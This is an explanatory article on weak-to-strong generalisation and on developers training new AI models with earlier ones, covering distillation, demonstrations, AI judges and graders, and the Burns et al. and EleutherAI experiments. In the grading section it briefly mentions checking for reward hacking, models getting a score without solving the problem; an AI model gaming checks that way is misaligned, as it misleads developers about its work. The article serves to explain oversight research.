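# Weak-to-strong generalisation and the training of new AI models by their predecessors

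## What does it mean for an earlier model to teach its successor?

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the finding that a capable AI model can learn a task from a weaker model's answers, errors included, and still do the task better than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study how people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such system to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

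The experiment also resembles a real practice among AI developers, who train new models partly on the output and judgements of existing ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) mentions techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data for Astra, which was released in September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company also told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. In cases like these, the earlier model is the older system, already trained and aligned (shaped to behave as its developer intends), and its successor is the new,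 more capable one.

### From base model to assistant

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, usually billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI says the text for GPT-6 Astra came to more than 10 trillion tokens. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about grammar, chemistry, programming and human behaviour, because all of these help with prediction, but it only continues text. Burns and colleagues note that the base version of GPT-4 is good at producing text like that in its pretraining data but does not readily follow instructions. Much of a successor's extra strength has come from pretraining. The scaling laws behind the GPT series held that a model improves with more parameters, data and computing power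 at this stage (Fortune, 2025).

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, to adapt the model to a task or a way of responding. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good reply, and the model learns to produce that reply.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The model writes its own replies, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human judgements. People cannot read every reply, so the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer, and uses its predictions as scores. For mathematics and code, a program can often score the replies by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the code.

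Each of these methods needs a teacher, meaning a source of replies, preferences or scores. In the first years of RLHF, the teachers were mostly people. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on RLHF, language models now write prompts, draft replies, label preferences and verify answers throughout post-training, the training done after pretraining.

### Distillation and its reverse

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and the usual direction is from a stronger model to a weaker one. In the technical sense, which Lambert traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. Ordinary training would tell the student only that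 Canberra is right. Distillation passes on all the probabilities, and with them the information that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Toledo. The student's training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

D(teacher ‖ student) = Σ teacher(x) · log [ teacher(x) / student(x) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token x. It is zero when the two models agree on all of them and positive otherwise.

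In everyday use, "distillation" more loosely means training a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote. This reduces the same divergence between teacher and student as the technical version, but the student learns from samples of the teacher's distribution instead of the distribution itself. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

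Whichever form they use, developers who have a stronger model teach a weaker one want a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one, so a perfect copy would be a complete success. But "at the absolute frontier there is no stronger model to distill from," as Lambert puts it, so when a company trains its most capable model yet, the best available teachers are weaker than the student is meant to become.

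Abram Demski, in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), calls training a stronger model with a weaker teacher "reverse distillation". Park, Bae and colleagues use the same term in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), and they call it "successive model transfer" when a post-trained model supervises a larger model of the next generation. They also point out that the teacher's own distribution minimises the divergence from the teacher, so a student that fully met the training objective would end up with the teacher's limits. Any improvement over the teacher must therefore come from something other than successful copying. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated the OpenAI experiments with public models, also concluded that weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the student not being too good at predicting the teacher's labels.

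"Weak" and "strong" describe what a model can reach with good training, which may differ from its current scores. In one experiment by Park and colleagues, the teacher had 4 billion parameters and had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, while the student had 8 billion and had not. The teacher averaged 38.66% on four sets of competition problems, and the student began at 25.98%. The gap was wider on four kinds of logic puzzle, with base models as the starting point, where the teacher averaged 44.65% and the student began at 5.04%. An earlier model can therefore be well ahead of its successor when the teaching starts, and this lead is a large part of its value as a teacher.

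### Three arrangements of teacher and student

Papers on this subject often switch between three situations within a paragraph. The situations differ in who supplies the training signal, how much more capable the student is than the teacher, and whether anyone has the ground truth, the correct labels for checking both teacher and student.

| Arrangement | Who teaches | How large the gap is | Whether ground truth exists |
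|---|---|---|---|
| People supervise a superhuman model | Human experts, perhaps with help from AI tools | Unknown, and likely to grow | Not for tasks that people cannot evaluate |
| A small model supervises a large one in the laboratory | A small model that learned the task from correct labels | The experimenter chooses it; it can be very large | Yes, but the experimenter withholds it from the student |
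| An earlier model supervises its successor | A finished model of the previous generation, alongside people and automatic checks | Usually about one generation; slight on some tests and wide on others | In part: for answers that a program can check, seldom for judgement or conduct |

OpenAI's summary of its research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes people as "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman systems. The standard example is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's wishes or is safe to run, and there is no answer key to check it against.

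In the laboratory version, researchers have the correct answers by design. The gap between teacher and student can also be far larger than a developer would face between one release and the next. The largest model that Burns and colleagues used took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. EleutherAI used a smaller gap, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion.

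The size of the gap between a real earlier model and its successor depends on the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra scores 97.6% and Sol 83.0%. On Terminal-Bench Science the scores are 64.6% and 22.4%, and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, they are 61.2 and 60.9. These are scores of finished models, so they already include whatever Astra gained from its teachers. They also cannot be converted into orders of magnitude of compute, so it is hard to say where the gap between real generations would fall on the laboratory's scale.

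The size of the gap between teacher and student matters because a closer teacher may be a better one. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a study of passing alignment from weaker to stronger models, a 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Gains were also larger when the student was bigger, with a step from 3 to 7 billion parameters producing more improvement than a step from 1.5 to 3 billion. Both results come from a single method and small models. If they hold more widely, a developer who moves up one generation at a time has an easier task than a human supervising a far more capable model.

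### Eliciting an ability and passing on conduct

"Teaching" covers two aims. One is elicitation, getting a model to use an ability it already has. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should already have a good sense of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows", without teaching it anything new. On this view, the labels mainly indicate which task the student should perform, and they can do so even when a fair number are wrong.

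*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this for an idealised case. The student is a two-layer neural network whose pretrained knowledge lies in separate groups of features, and the teacher is a specialist in one task. Training on the teacher's outputs leads the student to the right features for that task while preserving its general abilities. A two-layer network is much simpler than a language model, but the proof shows that this kind of elicitation is possible in principle.

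The other aim is to pass on values or norms of conduct, such as admitting a mistake or refusing a dangerous request. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) took small models already aligned with human preferences and transferred their behaviour to stronger models, which could show it more strongly. Developers tend to pursue both aims at once. In the system card for GPT-4.5, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI calls its methods for learning from smaller models "alignment techniques" and credits them with better steerability, understanding of nuance and natural conversation, which are partly matters of ability and partly of manner.

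The distinction matters because a student trained for ability should depart from its teacher whenever the teacher is wrong, but when the aim is conduct, the developer wants the successor to keep the earlier model's standards, and a departure may be a loss. Imagine an earlier model that reviews code, overlooks a subtle memory error and always tells the user when a test has failed. Its developer would like the successor to catch the error and keep the candour, but both behaviours are in the training data, and nothing there shows which one to keep. Pretraining on a great deal of code gives the successor some basis for spotting the memory error. It may or may not give the successor an equal basis for candour, and scores on coding problems don't measure that.

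Demski asks whether weak-to-strong generalisation belongs to alignment research or capabilities research. He argues that it matters most where accurate labels are scarce, and that human values are clearly such a domain. A solution, he adds, would not necessarily solve alignment as a whole.

### Measuring what the student recovers

Laboratory studies usually report their results as the performance gap recovered, or PGR. To compute it, the experimenter needs three scores on the same test. The first is the teacher's own ("weak"). Next comes the score of the strong model after training on the teacher's labels ("student"). The last is the score of another copy of the strong model after training on ground truth ("ceiling"), which stands for what the strong model could do with perfect supervision. Then

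PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of a test right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6.

A PGR of 1 means the weak labels trained the student as well as correct labels would have. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, as it would be if it copied the teacher perfectly, including its mistakes. A negative PGR means the student did worse than the teacher; a student at 55% in the example would have a PGR of −0.25.

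Such losses do occur. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, used ordinary on-policy distillation to train a student from a smaller teacher. On a mathematics competition, the teacher scored 51.3, while the student scored 56.7 before the training and about 50 after it. The experiment had no ceiling in the usual sense, but if the student's starting score is used as the ceiling, PGR is roughly −0.2.

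PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. A teacher at 60%, a student at 60.6% and a ceiling of 61% also give a PGR of 0.6, though the student gains only 0.6 percentage points. When the teacher and ceiling have the same score, the formula divides by zero. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all the models performed almost perfectly on them, which left no gap to recover.

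Calculating PGR also requires ground truth, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. A developer can obtain it for a successor's mathematics and much of its code, but very little of it for the successor's judgement or honesty. Nobody could calculate PGR for a superhuman model working on problems that people cannot evaluate, and EleutherAI concludes that even a model that happened to generalise well would need checking against something more reliable than unaided human supervision. Researchers can therefore observe the whole effect only in the laboratory. This raises the questions of which laboratory findings hold when an earlier model trains its successor, and what researchers can learn from them about people supervising a model more capable than themselves.

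## How do developers use earlier models to train later ones?

Among leading companies, OpenAI has most plainly acknowledged using smaller models to train a larger one, GPT-4.5. In the February 2025 system card, it says that models solving broader problems need a better understanding of human needs and intent, and that it developed "new, scalable alignment techniques" for this purpose. It does not name the smaller models or say how much data they produced, or whether that data consisted of conversations, preference labels or something else.

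OpenAI also does not say how much the techniques contributed. At the launch, it reported that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in between 56.8% and 63.2% of comparisons, depending on the set of queries. But GPT-4.5 also had much more pretraining, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

At the GPT-5 launch event in August 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that o3, an earlier reasoning model, had written a synthetic curriculum to teach GPT-5 complex topics, according to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. He expected each generation to do more of this work for the next. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes its data sources in one standard sentence, which covers the public internet, partner companies, and material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The last phrase might cover a curriculum from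 o3, but readers couldn't infer o3's role from it. OpenAI repeats the sentence in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on GPT-5.2. The EU disclosure for GPT-6 Astra is more useful because OpenAI names the models that generated data. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the company's models as modifications of one another in a "giant dependency graph" that OpenAI keeps secret.

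Anthropic describes a similar practice for its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document setting out the values and behaviour it wants, and explained that Claude uses the text to write conversations, suitable replies and rankings of possible replies, all of which "can be used to train future versions of Claude". The company also asked earlier Claude models to comment on the constitution, so they had a small part in setting the standard.

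Developers of open models routinely use earlier models to train later ones. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a study of models trained on their predecessors' output, cites Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of the growing use of synthetic data in fine-tuning.

### A smaller teacher can be the better one

OpenAI's statement compares the models by size, but size is a poor guide to which model is better at a given task. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest language model at its release, so any of its other models would have counted as smaller. One of them was o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In the launch scores from OpenAI's announcement, o3-mini was well ahead of GPT-4.5 on some tests and behind on others.

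| Test | o3-mini (high) | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 87.3% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 10.8% | 32.6% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.1% | 85.1% |

OpenAI has not said that it used o3-mini to train GPT-4.5. If it had trained GPT-4.5 on o3-mini's mathematics solutions, that would have been ordinary distillation, because o3-mini is much better at mathematics. If it had used o3-mini's solutions to freelance programming jobs, the teacher would have been the weaker model, even though o3-mini is stronger on SWE-bench, which also measures programming.

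When a smaller teacher starts out stronger than its student, the usual reason is reinforcement learning. In Park and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, only the smaller teacher had been trained this way. The teaching is ordinary distillation while the student catches up, and becomes weak-to-strong only if the student's answers surpass the teacher's. Which model is stronger also depends on the task. A model that could not solve a problem may still be able to rewrite a textbook page about it or check a solution against an answer key.

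### NVIDIA's iterative procedure

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes such teaching in unusual detail. Work by Burns and colleagues inspired the procedure, which NVIDIA called "iterative weak-to-strong alignment". The researchers classed models as weak or strong by their scores on a range of tests, regardless of size.

NVIDIA generated its first round of training data with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral, because it could already follow instructions, was capable and had a permissive licence. NVIDIA used Mixtral's output to fine-tune an unfinished version of its own 340-billion-parameter base model, and the resulting assistant outperformed Mixtral. In the second round, that assistant generated the data for a later version of the base model. NVIDIA concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model".

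The first student's base model already outperformed Mixtral's base model, so the result is consistent with elicitation. But this was a production process with no control group. Both the base model and the data improved between rounds, and NVIDIA credits both. The researchers also used human preference data, answer keys and programs that checked replies. NVIDIA trained no ceiling model, so a PGR can't be calculated from its results.

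The teachers were also related to their students in unusual ways. Mixtral, the first teacher, was another company's model, and the second teacher came from the same pretraining run as its student. Neither round exactly matches the case of a finished model teaching the next generation, though the second comes close.

### Preparing pretraining text

An earlier model can influence its successor before fine-tuning by selecting or rewriting its pretraining text. NVIDIA lists several such uses, including rephrasing web pages, producing examples to train a text-quality filter and writing material on subjects with little coverage on the web.

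*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a coding model. Alibaba's Qwen team gave the earlier Qwen3-Coder-480B pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and asked it to write several question-and-answer pairs of increasing depth for each page. The earlier model could decline when a page was too poor or confused, which reduced the risk of invented answers.

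In this kind of work the facts come from the page, and the teacher has to read well and follow instructions. A finished assistant does both much better than a base model, so the teacher can be better at this job than its successor, even when the successor will eventually know more. Qwen's teacher was also the larger model, with 480 billion parameters to the student's 80 billion.

Researchers can also adapt the rewriting to the student. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents SynPro, which rewards the rewriting model for good prose, faithfulness to the source and covering what the student has not yet learned. When the student stops improving on a reference text, the researchers update the rewriting model and generate a new batch of text from the same documents.

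The benefit of rewritten text is limited. According to the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scaling laws that account for the synthetic share of pretraining data show gains levelling off earlier than usual. Larger models reach their best performance on comparatively fewer tokens than smaller ones, which matters for a successor meant to be larger than its teacher.

### Writing demonstrations

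A demonstration is a complete reply that an earlier model writes for a later one to imitate. It passes on more of the earlier model's traits than any other training signal, because the later model trains on the wording, tone and mistakes as well as the answer. NVIDIA had a model write three-turn conversations, playing both the assistant and a user whose personality had been described to it. The researchers removed polite phrases from the user's turns to make them more like real questions.

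Demonstrations can teach a model how to behave as well as how to do tasks. NVIDIA wanted its model to admit when it could not do something, such as look up today's news without internet access. The researchers showed a language model some human-written examples, had it generate many more requests that NVIDIA's model could not fulfil, and told it to decline each one. This teacher did not need to be more capable than the student, because the researchers had already decided what the right reply was.

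AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, so a demonstration for them is a trajectory, a record of every action and its result. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how developers trained a family of open models on trajectories. The main teachers were two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which invented the tasks and attempted them. The students first trained on all the attempts, successful or not, and then again on the correct ones towards the end. The five students that went through this stage had between 3.7 billion and 375 billion parameters. This was surely ordinary distillation for the smallest, but parameter counts alone don't show whether it was for the largest.

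Developers can remove a teacher model's failed attempts before training a student on the rest. If the teacher completes 40% of its tasks and an automatic check discards the other attempts, the student trains only on successes, so the demonstrations are better than the teacher's usual work. However, they leave out the hardest tasks, because the teacher never completed them.

Developers can also make training data from failures. *Motif 3* (2026) describes fine-tuning a preliminary model and using it to find the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed trajectories. The developers generated similar situations, obtained corrected actions and added them to the training data. They then trained the final model from the original pretrained model, so the preliminary model influenced it only through the data. Both models had the same pretraining, so neither was weaker in that respect.

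### Supplying reasoning traces

Developers can prepare a new model for reinforcement learning by first training it to imitate an earlier model's reasoning traces, which are the working that a model writes before its final answer. Reinforcement learning is hard to start from nothing because a model that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training allows 16 attempts at each problem. The model will solve only about 1.6% of the problems at least once. If imitating the traces raises its success rate to 20% per attempt, it will solve about 97% of them at least once.

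According to *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an outside analysis by the research organisation Forethought, AI companies mix answers or traces from successful reinforcement learning runs into the pretraining or preparatory data of later models. Qwen published a related procedure. Its earlier coding model attempted programming tasks as an agent, and the team used rules to discard trajectories that failed, ended improperly or contained malformed commands. The team then trained the new model on the remaining trajectories during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The new model's performance rose with the amount of mid-training data.

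The earlier model is almost always better at the task at first, but its successor can overtake it. Once the successor can find some solutions of its own, reinforcement learning scores those directly, so the successor is no longer judged against the earlier model's skill. On-policy distillation can also prepare a successor for reinforcement learning.

### Ranking replies

An earlier model can also choose the better of two replies. The student can write both, and the training signal is only which one the earlier model chose. The earlier model may therefore reward a reply that it could not have written, provided it recognises that the reply is better.

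The best-known origin of this practice is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. First, a model criticises its own replies against written principles, rewrites them and trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. AI feedback replaced human labels of harmful and harmless replies, but people still wrote the principles.

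The principles are often written as instructions to a judge. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot and turned their contributions into 75 principles, the first of which was "Choose the response that is the least dangerous or hateful". Anthropic has more recently described a method in which one Claude model's rankings can be used to train a later one, whereas the judge in the original method was not a model from an earlier generation.

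NVIDIA's tests show how much the choice of judge can matter. At first, its researchers asked a language model which of two replies was better, asked again with the order reversed, and kept the verdict only if it stayed the same. Later they used a reward model to score each reply. On a set of comparisons chosen to be difficult, where guessing would be right half the time, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted language model 54%.

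The better judge was not a weak teacher, because NVIDIA had built it on the same 340-billion-parameter base model as the student and trained it with 10,000 human preference examples. For mathematics problems with known answers, the researchers labelled the correct reply as the preferred one without using the judge.

### Grading

A grader scores a single reply or marks it as pass or fail. Developers can use the result to filter demonstrations or as the reward in reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's researchers used a reward model to score conversations for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and dropped those that fell below a threshold. For programming, they had a language model assess the exercises and their solutions, and kept about 800,000 examples after filtering. Training on these raised the student's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.3% to 70.7%.

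How capable a grader must be depends on what information it has besides the student's answer. A model can mark a mathematics problem that it could not solve if it has a reference answer. Otherwise, it has to follow the argument and find any errors, which a grader weaker than the student may miss. A detailed rubric helps, but less than a reference answer. According to Coconote's transcript of the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's staff said they had interviewed users of coding tools and turned traits such as autonomy and communication into a rubric for shaping the model's behaviour. A grader using such a rubric does not have to decide what makes a good collaborator, but it still has to judge whether the model's behaviour meets the criteria.

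Automatic checks can fail too. *K2-Horizon* reports that its developers checked for reward hacking (getting the score without solving the problem) in their largest model's passing attempts on a test of command-line tasks. The same precaution makes sense when a model's verdict is used as the reward.

### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to generate training data with models is cost. NVIDIA says good human data is slow and expensive to collect, and it used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples in its whole alignment process. Models generated over 98% of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning.

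An earlier model also saves time because it is available before its successor is finished. NVIDIA aligned unfinished versions of its base model while pretraining continued, which let it improve the data in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that high-quality post-training data takes time to design and collect, and argues that market pressure left OpenAI short of time to develop GPT-5.

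Suitable human data becomes scarcer as models improve. NVIDIA found that permissively licensed datasets were increasingly inadequate for training the best-aligned models. Any competent writer can produce a demonstration for a weak model, but improving on a strong model's draft in law or chemistry may take a specialist, and few are available to hire. An earlier model can produce a draft on any subject, though the draft may contain errors that only a specialist would notice.

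Developers also want continuity, because users get used to a model's manner and other companies build software around what it will and won't do. Forethought adds that a company knows the faults of behaviour it has already tested in billions of conversations, while new behaviour may bring surprises. GPT-4.5 inherited much of OpenAI's earlier training in refusing harmful requests, and its results were close to GPT-4o's. On the standard refusal test, 99% of its replies were safe, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. On StrongReject, which tests resistance to attempts to trick a model into harmful replies, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and GPT-4o 0.37, while the reasoning model o1 scored 0.87. OpenAI does not say whether data from earlier models contributed to the resemblance, and similar training methods could have produced it without such data. Forethought argues that behaviour can also pass unintentionally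 from one generation of models to the next.

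## What did the original weak-to-strong experiments find?

Developers' accounts rarely show how much a successor gained from its teacher, because measuring the gain requires comparing the successor with a second copy trained without that teacher. Burns and colleagues built their study around such comparisons. OpenAI released the study in December 2023, and a revised version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

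### Design

Each PGR was calculated from the scores of three fine-tuned models. The researchers trained a small base model on ground-truth labels to make the weak teacher, then a larger base model on the teacher's labels, and a second copy of the larger model on ground-truth labels to find the ceiling.

For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. Questions about the same passage stayed in the same half. The labels were probabilities, so if the teacher rated an answer 70% likely to be correct, training pushed the student towards the same figure.

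All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, with GPT-4 at the top. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not the released GPT-2.

The researchers checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, which risked tuning those methods to the test. As a safeguard, they left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process.

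### Three kinds of task

The first group of tasks came from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. For a multiple-choice science question, the model read the question and one candidate answer, then judged whether that answer was correct. Yes and no were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

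The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model read the moves leading to a position and had to give the best next move. Each teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. The models had already learned some chess from their pretraining data, which included games between fairly strong players.

For the third task, reward modelling, the researchers used OpenAI's own data from training ChatGPT's reward models. The model read a conversation and two possible replies, gave each reply a score, and predicted which one a person had preferred:

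probability that the person preferred reply 2 = σ(score of reply 2 − score of reply 1)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. The researchers measured how often the prediction matched the human choice. They did not use the resulting reward models to train an assistant.

### Results of naive fine-tuning

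Students outperformed their teachers for almost every combination of model sizes, even with naive fine-tuning. The share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with naive fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even at very wide gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes above 40% at small gaps | PGR falls |
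| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | PGR changes little |

In the chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers ended up worse at chess than base models of the same size that had not been fine-tuned on puzzles. PGR alone doesn't measure this kind of harm because its formula leaves out the student's starting score, which a developer would want to know before letting an earlier model train a successor. Teaching in several smaller steps, through models of intermediate size, improved the chess results.

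On the language tasks, much of the students' ability was easy to bring out. On many datasets, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Training on weak labels also improved the student's internal representation of the task, even where its answers remained wrong. The researchers measured this by training linear probes on ground truth. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A probe on the base model reached 72% accuracy. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth.

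The effect also appeared in image recognition. AlexNet, an early image classifier, identified 56.6% of test images correctly. It then labelled images for a classifier built on DINO, a stronger vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%.

### How much the students copied

Since naive fine-tuning rewards a student for matching its teacher, Burns and colleagues looked for signs that students were copying errors.

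When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the student had gone through the data once. Models usually overfit by memorising examples they have seen repeatedly, but these students were still seeing new examples, so they were learning the teacher's pattern of mistakes.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires ground-truth labels. On the language tasks, the researchers also tried stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels, which requires no ground truth. This achieved only about a third of the improvement.

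The second measure was how often student and teacher gave the same answer. If a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time, so any higher agreement means that the student shares some of the teacher's mistakes. On all three tasks, naively trained students often agreed with their teachers at a rate noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy.

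Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. The researchers found this surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit any pattern, including errors. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the type of errors in the labels as well as their number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. The student could not predict which labels were wrong, and it became much more accurate than the labels. When the labels instead came from a teacher that relied on a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could easily reproduce the teacher's errors and barely improved on its accuracy.

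In a more extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so the student could copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. A student that can easily predict its teacher's answers may therefore perform almost no better than the teacher, however capable the student is.

### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their auxiliary confidence loss gives weight to the student's own answer as well as the teacher's:

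L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. The first term is naive fine-tuning, with the teacher's label as the target.

In the second term, the target f̂_t(x) is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 (yes) if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 (no) otherwise. This term reinforces the student's current answer. The researchers adjusted t so that half of the answers in each batch of examples rounded to yes, in line with the balance of the datasets.

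The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It began at zero, so the student at first learned only from the teacher's labels. Over the first 20% of training, α rose to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the teacher's answer and its own. Suppose the teacher puts the chance of yes at 30% and the student puts it at 80%, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. Naive fine-tuning would pull the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. With α at 0.5, the target is 65%, so the student becomes less confident but still answers yes.

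With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues reported that GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when a GPT-2-level model taught it this way.

The improved students agreed with their teachers less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the teachers' errors. In a few of the best cases, they matched the truth more closely than the labels they had trained on. A theoretical analysis in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also links greater student confidence to a better chance of outperforming the teacher.

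However, the loss strengthens the student's leaning whether or not its disagreement with the weak supervisor is sound. It works when pretraining has made that leaning reliable, which is a reasonable assumption for science questions but less obviously so for conduct.

The method is also hard to apply to written replies, which can take any form. It relies on choosing a threshold from the known balance of answers, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

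Most of the alternatives the researchers tried were disappointing. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not once 70% to 80% were. Neither restricting how far the student's parameters could move nor averaging them over the course of training brought a significant improvement. The researchers did not tune every method fully, so some might work better with more tuning.

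### Small gaps and the EleutherAI replication

Some of these findings change when the gap between teacher and student is small, as it usually is between an earlier model and its successor. The confidence loss performed slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, and it could lower performance when the gap was small. On reward modelling, students close to their teachers usually kept improving throughout training, without the later fall in accuracy.

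A small gap between teacher and student therefore seems to make naive fine-tuning safer and special corrections less useful. But students agreed with their teachers more when the two were closer in size, so a successor only slightly stronger than its teacher may copy a larger share of the teacher's mistakes.

EleutherAI tested a moderate gap between public models, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Meta's Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed the teacher on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models or on the teacher and student coming from the same family.

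EleutherAI then tried to improve the result, mostly without success:

- **Relabelling.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- **Other losses.** The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but statistical tests gave only weak evidence of a real benefit (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). Two other changes to training, one penalising uncertainty and one skipping examples on which the student was already confident, were no more convincing.
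- **Probes.** The researchers trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations, then used them to answer the questions directly, to discard suspicious labels or to replace the labels. These occasionally beat the ordinary student but did poorly on many datasets.

EleutherAI's weak result for the confidence loss is consistent with OpenAI's results. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's scale and found that the loss had made little difference for OpenAI at that point either. The estimate assumes that compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a student with 16 times as many parameters as its teacher would have used about 256 times as much compute. OpenAI's large gains came at gaps thousands of times wider. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also tested the confidence loss and found a slight improvement.

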